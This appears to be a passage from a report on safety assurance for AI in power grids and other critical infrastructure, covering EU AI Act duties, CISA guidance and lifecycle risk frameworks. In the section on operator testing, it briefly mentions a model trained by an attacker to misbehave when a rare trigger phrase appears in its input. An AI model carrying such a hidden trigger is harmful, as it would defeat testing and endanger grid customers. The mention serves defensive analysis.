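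These duties depend on whether an AI system is high-risk. The high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act include those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A tool that forecasts a grid company's staffing needs would not normally qualify.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to protect people or property from harm, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

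The congestion assistant is a borderline case. Its developer determines the intended purpose and could describe the product as a cheap alternative to paying power stations, which sounds like performance optimisation. But a wrong recommendation can overload a line. The developer could reply that a malfunction alone endangers nobody because the check and the controller come afterwards. That reply is weak if the company's own risk budget depends on limiting unsafe recommendations to keep the grid safe. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

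An Annex III system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document this assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. A grid company should also ask to see it, since the company may know of dangers that the developer has overlooked.

The duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 26 do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and the National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

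Because the product laws for railways and aviation are in Section B of Annex I, only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the Act apply directly to their high-risk AI. Sector legislation is to introduce the substance of Articles 8 to 15. The supplier of an obstacle detector for trains will therefore not have to follow Article 13 as it stands from either of the new dates.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Because the date of the first unit is what counts, a developer that sells one copy of the assistant in November 2027 can sell identical copies in 2030 without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could encourage a developer to leave an ageing model unchanged while the grid around it changes. A grid company can avoid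 this problem by writing the requirements of Article 13 into its contract now.

### What security agencies tell operators to demand

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the switches in a substation. The most directly relevant guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries. It is voluntary. The agencies advise infrastructure operators to demand the following from vendors:

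- explicit details of the AI features in a product
- a software bill of materials and information on the supply chain of the models, including where they run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a clear policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data
- an answer on whether the product can work on site or without constant internet access
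- conditions for switching AI features on and off, under the operator's control

The duty to give notice of improper advice is especially valuable. Ordinary disclosure policies cover security vulnerabilities, but a model can recommend a harmful switching action without any flaw an attacker could exploit. Under this duty, a vendor that learns of such a case from one grid company would have to warn the others.

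The list covers control better than evidence. It includes no test results or operating domain, although the agencies elsewhere suggest that operators work with vendors to understand the vendors' testing. They give a fictional example in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they mention in it is that the company might replace equipment too early. A generator that fails without warning would be worse, but a vendor who received this description might never test for that.

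CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new operating data, which conflicts with keeping evidence valid because a test result applies only to the version tested. They also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, which resolves the conflict if the operator can refuse a version until that validation is complete. The policy on data has a similar drawback. A grid company that forbids its vendor to train on operating data protects sensitive information, but the next model may learn nothing about the new Sunday outages.

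The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and to include AI failures in their existing safety procedures. They are unusually firm about language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### General-purpose models as components

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a language model that turns the power-flow figures into a written explanation for the controller. The model makes no safety decision, but a fluent explanation that supports a bad proposal could raise the controllers' miss rate, which the company measured in a simulator trial with the old explanations.

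The model's provider can't supply the missing evidence. It built the model for general use and never tested it on switching advice, so it has no operating domain to pass on. It may also refuse to disclose its training data and test results. Thapa and colleagues describe such black-box dependencies as a normal condition of critical infrastructure, and unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as one cause of slow recovery. They also describe "shadow AI", where staff use unapproved tools. When an engineer asks a public chatbot about a fault, for example, no evidence is handed over.

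When a company builds someone else's model into a high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. In practice, though, a company that downloads an open-source general-purpose model may find nobody willing to sign such an agreement.

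A grid company can also legally become a provider by changing the purpose of a general AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use. The July 2026 amendment makes breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines but keeps this exemption.

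In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of "many hands", where responsibility is spread across a model provider, a system provider and a deployer. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agent ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Even with complete disclosure of the results from Anthropic's offices, the newspaper would not have known what to expect.

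Published research supplies little evidence that a buyer could use. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of language models for transport. Only one included even a partial risk management system, and only one included a partial vulnerability assessment. Many of these studies tested ideas rather than products, so commercial suppliers may do more than these counts suggest.

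### Partial remedies

In conventional safety engineering, the supplier of a component often provides a safety manual that states what the component does, how it can fail and which conditions the buyer must maintain. Car suppliers may also develop a part for assumed requirements, which the car maker must then check against the real vehicle. This approach suits an obstacle detector with stated limits on light and distance. The provider of a general-purpose model can't write a useful manual for every possible use. The assistant's developer could write one for a single use, such as explaining up to 20 power-flow figures in one language, but would have to produce the evidence itself.

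An AI bill of materials lists the models, data, software and services in a product. It can reveal an unnoticed shared dependency, such as a forecasting model used by both the assistant and the supposedly independent power-flow check, where one error could defeat both. The list also helps after an incident, when a supplier needs to find every customer with the faulty version. Thapa and colleagues treat such lists as a way to trace where components come from. CISA and its partners note that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, while a G7 group has discussed additions. Even a complete list shows only what a product contains, not how well a listed forecasting model performs in a storm.

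Contracts can require things that the law does not, such as near-miss data and advance notice of updates. They work best between parties with similar bargaining power. A large transmission company can negotiate with a specialised software firm, but a small utility that buys access to a leading language model will probably have to accept standard terms. Another limit is that contractual compensation after a blackout does not help the people who lost power.

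Of the remedies, only testing by the infrastructure operator produces evidence about the local grid and its controllers. The agencies recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to more realistic systems outside live operation, and only then testing in production. These tests can't fully replace disclosure, because if an attacker has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase, ordinary test cases will almost never trigger that behaviour.

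Testing also takes more time if the component keeps changing. The earlier simulator trial used 103 unsafe proposals. To be realistic, a trial should have only one unsafe proposal in ten, so each trial needs 1,030 proposals. If the provider updates the language model every month, twelve trials a year at four minutes per proposal take 824 hours, or about 41 hours for each of the 20 controllers. The company could manage one such trial a year but hardly twelve. If the provider won't keep a version fixed for a year, the developer should replace the language model with a conventional program that inserts the power-flow figures into sentences engineers have written in advance.

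## Whole-lifecycle frameworks and the evidence for them

Good hand-offs keep evidence intact between stages, but a grid company also has to plan which evidence each stage will produce. Research projects, companies and public bodies have published frameworks for planning this over the whole life of an AI component. Most aim to combine trustworthiness with risk assessment, but a company can do both without either influencing the other.

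### A test for integration

Suppose one team at the grid company works through ALTAI's questions while another carries out the hazard analysis. Both can finish their reports without speaking to each other. The work is integrated only if it meets four conditions:

- All teams work from one list of hazards and other harms.
- Every requirement traces back to a hazard or to a right, such as privacy.
- Every assumption has a monitoring indicator.
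- Findings from operation can reopen design decisions, including the requirements themselves.

In an invented example of what can otherwise go wrong, the privacy team has the software delete controllers' names from the assistant's log every night so that managers can't use it to rank staff. The safety team inserts 240 unsafe test proposals a year, 12 for each of the 20 controllers, and starts a review if controllers miss more than 24 in total. If two controllers accept all of theirs and the other 18 catch all of theirs, the total missed is exactly 24 and no review follows. The company has then lost its last safeguard whenever one of those two is on duty, and nobody can find out because the log has no names.

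Both teams have met their own requirements. With a shared list, each would have seen that the other depended on the log. They could have replaced the names with codes that only a training officer can decode.

### The design views of AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic within one framework. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million, according to its coordinator's presentation, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026).

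Leyli-abadi and colleagues design a system through three views. The *operational* view shows everyone and everything that interacts with the system, including operators, supervisors, regulators, simulators and physical conditions. Drawing this view for the congestion assistant would give engineers a reason to ask about the outage planners, who never use the software but undermined a test result when they moved double outages to Sundays.

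The *functional* view divides the system's work into eight functions. Some support decisions directly, such as anticipating future events and choosing how people and AI share the work. Others support oversight, such as collecting the operator's feedback, checking compliance with regulations and watching the AI for anomalies.

The *logical* view arranges these functions into components. The human and the AI both receive information from the decision environment and work together through an interface. A regulatory officer then checks the final decision against trustworthiness indicators. Checking every decision would be impractical in a control room where six proposals may arrive in half an hour. An internal reviewer could instead examine a sample of past decisions and report to the regulator.

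The framework derives requirements by using ALTAI's questions during design and by dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A requirement can therefore be traced to an ethical concern or a hazard, which meets the second condition. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the two methods complementary but give no procedure for merging their results into one list.

They also compared the three sectors and found that decisions have similar characteristics in all of them, especially in railways and air traffic, but that the impacts are largely specific to each sector. A grid company could therefore reuse a railway's indicators of operator trust more safely than its list of hazards.

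### Indicators, scenarios and a result from 2026

The project's 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios cover reliability, adaptability and efficiency. According to CORDIS, programs called perturbation agents disturb the simulated networks with cyberattacks and failures, and recovery metrics measure how well the AI recovers. To test the congestion assistant, such an agent could report an open coupler as closed and record how many of the assistant's unsafe proposals then pass the power-flow check.

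A long list of indicators doesn't by itself meet the third condition, because someone still has to tie each one to an assumption and set a threshold.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) tests AI control on the project's grid benchmark, but it does not test the framework itself. The controller is a program that simulates the effects of possible actions before it chooses one. The simulated grid has 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators, and each scenario lasts a week. In the final test, the program completed 189 of 208 scenarios.

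The 19 failures do not show how often a real grid would fail, because the benchmark scenarios are not a random sample of real weeks and the program acted without a person who could reject its choices. Still, the result does not support handing a grid over to such a program.

The developers had evaluated 14 variants in 33 runs on the same 208 validation scenarios, so they needed a separate final test to see how the chosen version performed on new cases. That version's score fell from 72.93 in validation to 64.39 in the final test, even though it completed five more scenarios. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but anyone who looked only at the number of completed scenarios would have concluded that performance improved.

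The entry also had a small failure in the move from local testing to the competition platform. In local tests, the program used the current network to recalculate how power shifts between lines, but on the platform it used a copy of the grid that the platform did not update.

The project has been late to test its software as a whole. Bessa reported in February 2026 that developers had tested the components within the project and planned to integrate them at the French grid company RTE in April. One component predicts when an AI agent is about to fail. If its warnings prove accurate, it could provide the kind of indicator the third condition requires.

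### GridOptions and its missing risk assessment

Leyli-abadi and colleagues demonstrated the framework on GridOptions, the tool TenneT already used in its control room. They marked which of the framework's functions the tool had. GridOptions supports the operator's decisions, but it doesn't directly address learning, trust or motivation. Its developers still had to quantify its uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

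The most important gap is the lack of a comprehensive risk assessment, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call "a fundamental first step" towards assessing the tool's trustworthiness but describe as still to come. Under the first condition, the hazard list should come before the design, so the work was done in the wrong order.

The danger was probably limited, because GridOptions only advises and TenneT's usual simulator checked the selected plans. TenneT may also have assessed the tool under its normal procedures for new software. The demonstration shows that the framework can reveal gaps in an existing tool, but not what happens when a team follows the framework from the start.

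CORDIS also lists a 2025 evaluation of how users experienced an AI-based tool for grid congestion. Such a study can help improve the tool's display, but it can't replace a risk assessment, because controllers may like a tool that occasionally misleads them.

### Engineering cycles from industry and defence

Thales, a French company that builds systems for aviation, space and defence, helped found Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* adds a layer, algorithm engineering, between conventional system engineering and writing the software.

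At the system level, engineers describe all foreseeable operating conditions and analyse safety and security. Safety objectives may then limit how large an error the algorithm can make. In the new layer, engineers define the component's operating domain by working down from the system's requirements and up from the data. Working up from the data could have exposed the congestion assistant's problem with Sundays, since its training data contained no case with both low load and two lines out of service.

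The rest of development follows the W-shaped process. On the final hardware, engineers also measure memory use, power consumption and the software's longest response time. Thales expects runtime assurance to matter more as AI becomes more autonomous, because checks during development will cover less of what the system might do.

The cycle is weaker on the fourth condition. New data or changed conditions can trigger retraining, but retraining is the wrong response if the fault lies in a requirement or a shared sensor. If the assistant gave bad advice because it received a false coupler position, a retrained model would receive the same false position.

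The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI follows a similar cycle and adds a risk assessment to the process of buying a system. Fateh Kaakai and Michel Barreteau of Thales co-wrote both documents, so the similarity is not independent support for either. The white paper is not a binding guideline and calls its approach "food for thought". It recommends that Europe develop an AI risk management framework for defence and set up a shared repository of AI risks, so a common hazard list is still a proposal in this sector.

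### Risk scores and a shared system model

*AI_TAF* (2025), from a Dutch company and two universities, sets out six phases that a team repeats at each stage of the life cycle. The team describes the system and its owners, then assesses threats, impacts and vulnerabilities, calculates risks and chooses controls. For each threat to each part of the system, it multiplies three scores:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

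As with other single figures for risk, very different threats can get the same score, so the paper advises readers to look at the three separate scores as well. Vulnerability depends on the share of available controls the organisation has in place. A grid company with nine controls out of ten would get a good vulnerability score even if the missing one were independent data for the power-flow check.

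Unusually, the method also adjusts the risk level based on an assessor's rating of the responsible team on qualities such as ethics, resilience and technical skill. A rating of medium or better lowers the risk by one level, and a poor rating raises it. Competent staff do reduce risk, but the paper acknowledges that the size of the adjustment is a rule of thumb.

In the paper's worked example, a small online shop treats very high risks at once, postpones high ones until the next year and accepts the rest, so a good team rating alone could delay action by a year. The adjustment would also count the same safeguard twice if a grid company's measured miss rate for its controllers already reflects their skill.

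The shop's customer-service chatbot has one administrator, and the assessment covers only the operation stage. The example therefore can't test the main claim of a whole-lifecycle method, that findings pass from one stage to the next. The paper leaves trials in live projects and comparisons with other frameworks to future work.

The Spyderisk tool comes closer to a single hazard list. Senior and Taylor are extending it from cybersecurity to AI in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*. The user draws a model of the computers, data, software and people in a system, and the tool finds threats by matching patterns. In one pattern, a loss of integrity in the training data makes the training algorithm unreliable. Engineers can use the model during design and rerun it with new information during operation.

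Spyderisk raises the likelihood of a threat when it finds a more likely cause than the current one. This is reasonable for ranking problems but could underestimate the total. For example, if wrong forecasts and wrong sensor data each caused 0.4 unsafe recommendations a year, the total would be 0.8, but the most likely cause alone would account for only 0.4. A grid company would therefore still need its risk budget. Spyderisk's AI extension is also at an early stage and so far focuses on accuracy and fairness.

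The table applies the four conditions to these proposals.

| Proposal | One hazard list | Traced requirements | Assumptions with indicators | Findings reopen design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4REALNET | Still to come for GridOptions | From ethical concerns and hazards | Many indicators, so far mainly for simulation | Feedback improves the AI; path to the hazard list unclear |
| Thales | Safety and security analysed at system level | Strongest for technical requirements | Strongest for the operating domain | Mainly through retraining |
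| *AI_TAF* | A new assessment at each stage | Controls linked to threats | Logs can inform threat scores | Allowed, but not demonstrated |
| Spyderisk | One model for all stages | Controls linked to threats | New information can change the scores | Possible by rerunning the model |

### DNV's definition and NIST's planned profile

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, defines the risk of AI as the risk of the whole system with AI minus the risk without it. Bach's *The role of stakeholders in fostering and maintaining trust* explains this definition and divides stakeholders into three groups. For the congestion assistant, the primary stakeholders would be customers who may lose power, the users would be controllers, and the non-users would include developers and regulators. This division helps trace requirements to rights, because customers in a rural district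 can suffer from the assistant's advice without seeing it.

The subtraction can hide a new hazard behind a favourable result. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers without the assistant carry out 0.03 unsafe switching actions a year. With it, they carry out 0.01 on its advice and 0.005 on their own plans. The AI risk is then 0.015 − 0.03, or −0.015 a year, so the assistant makes the grid safer overall. But the unsafe actions that still occur could include a new kind, such as reconnecting a line that a crew is repairing because the assistant proposed it. The company should use the difference to decide whether the assistant is worth having, and the hazard list to decide what to fix.

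DNV also interviewed 19 experts and turned its findings into 11 guiding questions for projects. The experts came from fields such as healthcare, government and telecommunications, but none came from power grids, railways or aviation. The questions may still suit a control room, but the interviews are weak evidence for that.

In the United States, NIST is adapting its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, as Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced on 7 April in *Concept Note*. The planned profile would guide infrastructure operators towards suitable practices and help them communicate requirements to developers and suppliers. It would cover the whole life cycle, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and thorough testing. One example is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", which is close to the third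 condition.

NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. A draft may appear under an unexpected name, because the agency now uses "super intelligence" for its AI work, as on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised in September 2026.

A related NIST draft from October, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), gives guidance on combining risks from cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, operational technology and AI so that executives could compare them in financial, reputational and other terms. This would help to create a shared list of risks, but ranking harms by their cost to the company could place a power cut in a poor district too low.

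### What surveys of practice have found

The fourth condition also seems to be the weakest point in published research. Nirujan and colleagues mapped the 44 studies in their review to stages of the life cycle. Among studies of monitoring and runtime assurance, 13 addressed the monitoring stage but only 2 addressed requirements. They conclude that existing methods rarely connect operational signals, development records, human responsibility and compliance evidence in a closed loop.

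When the two reviewers selected studies at the full-text stage, their initial agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen different studies.

Some designs in the review are exceptions and include the return path that a control room needs. In one medical imaging system, software compares the AI's findings with radiologists' reports across several hospitals. Clinical staff investigate disagreements, and their conclusions go back into the monitoring process. In railway AI, researchers have linked development software to certification so that changes in operation can trigger a new safety evaluation.

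Ordinary software projects seem far from this. Nirujan and colleagues describe an analysis of 85 open-source projects that already used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers mostly logged technical measures such as training performance and rarely recorded fairness or privacy results. In another analysis, of 53,925 projects, developers adopted simple experiment-tracking tools much more often than tools for detecting drift. Safety-critical companies may keep better records than open-source developers, but they often recruit from the same profession and use the same tools.

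The problems grow when AI plans and carries out several steps itself. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed such agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They examined safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. All four fields had the same gaps:

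- no safety guarantees suited to the field when conditions change or someone attacks the system
- no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness
- little connection between formal verification and runtime monitoring
- inadequate human oversight of agents

The third gap affects integration directly, because nobody will know when a proof no longer applies unless someone monitors its assumptions. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a common framework with graded levels of certification, like those in aviation and car safety. Their finding that the fields share these problems supports a common structure, but each grid or railway would still need its own list of hazards and thresholds.

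### Whether integration finds more faults

The strongest evidence for integration would be a comparison with separate processes on faults found, cost or incidents. The published support for the frameworks described here is mainly reasoning, prototypes, simulations and worked examples.

A comparison based on incidents would be almost impossible for a system like the congestion assistant. If integration halved unsafe actions from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, researchers would need roughly 4,700 years of operation in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with 100 control rooms in each group, the study would take about 47 years.

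Planting faults would be more practical. If teams with separate processes find half of the faults and teams with an integrated process find 70%, a study would need about 93 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means ten projects per group with ten faults in each. The number needed would be higher in practice, because one good engineer may find most of the faults in a project.

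Case studies can show that a process is feasible and how much work it takes, and they can reveal particular faults, but not what the same team would have found with separate processes. Teams are also more likely to publish projects they finished. SMIRK's developers connected hazards, requirements, data and tests in one safety case and still ended up with two different limits for the same error, so linking the evidence doesn't reliably prevent such faults.

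### The cost objection

Integration takes time, and the model may change before the team has finished. Thales acknowledges that repeating the whole development cycle for every rapid update takes too long and costs too much to be feasible. Its example is a target-recognition system that needs an update because the enemy has covered its tanks with vegetation overnight. Nirujan and colleagues find a similar obstacle in ordinary software, where developers resist tools that require them to reorganise their work.

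One reply is that links between hazards, requirements and tests save work when something changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that producing all the evidence for the congestion assistant takes 100 working days. Without links, the company can't tell what a change affects, so it has to repeat all of that work. Links reduce the repeated work to 45 days, but they take 120 days to build and 15 days a year to maintain.

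| Changes per year | Days per year without links | Days per year with links | Time to recover the 120 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15 | never |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 3 years |
| 4 | 400 | 195 | 7 months |
| 12 | 1,200 | 555 | 2 months |

The last row also supports the objection, since 555 days of work a year would occupy more than two full-time engineers. The saving also depends on correct links. If nobody has linked the outage plan to the test results, the company will skip the tests that the new Sunday outages require.

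Thales wants industry and the authorities to develop methods for approving small changes step by step, with explicit trade-offs between safety and the mission. A grid company seldom has to accept such a trade-off at short notice, as an army may have to, because it can usually keep the old model or stop using the assistant on the affected days while it completes the tests.

Safeguards cost more to add once a company depends on the AI. Pendleton and colleagues also argue that current investment is large enough to pay for them. That may be true of large AI companies, but a small utility that buys their products has a much smaller budget.

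Such a utility could spread the work over time. Nirujan and colleagues describe a model with quality gates, where a project must show that it is ready to move closer to production. The utility could start with the hazards that might injure someone or cut off customers, and link those to requirements and indicators before the congestion assistant gives live advice. It could add the remaining links before extending the assistant to more substations.
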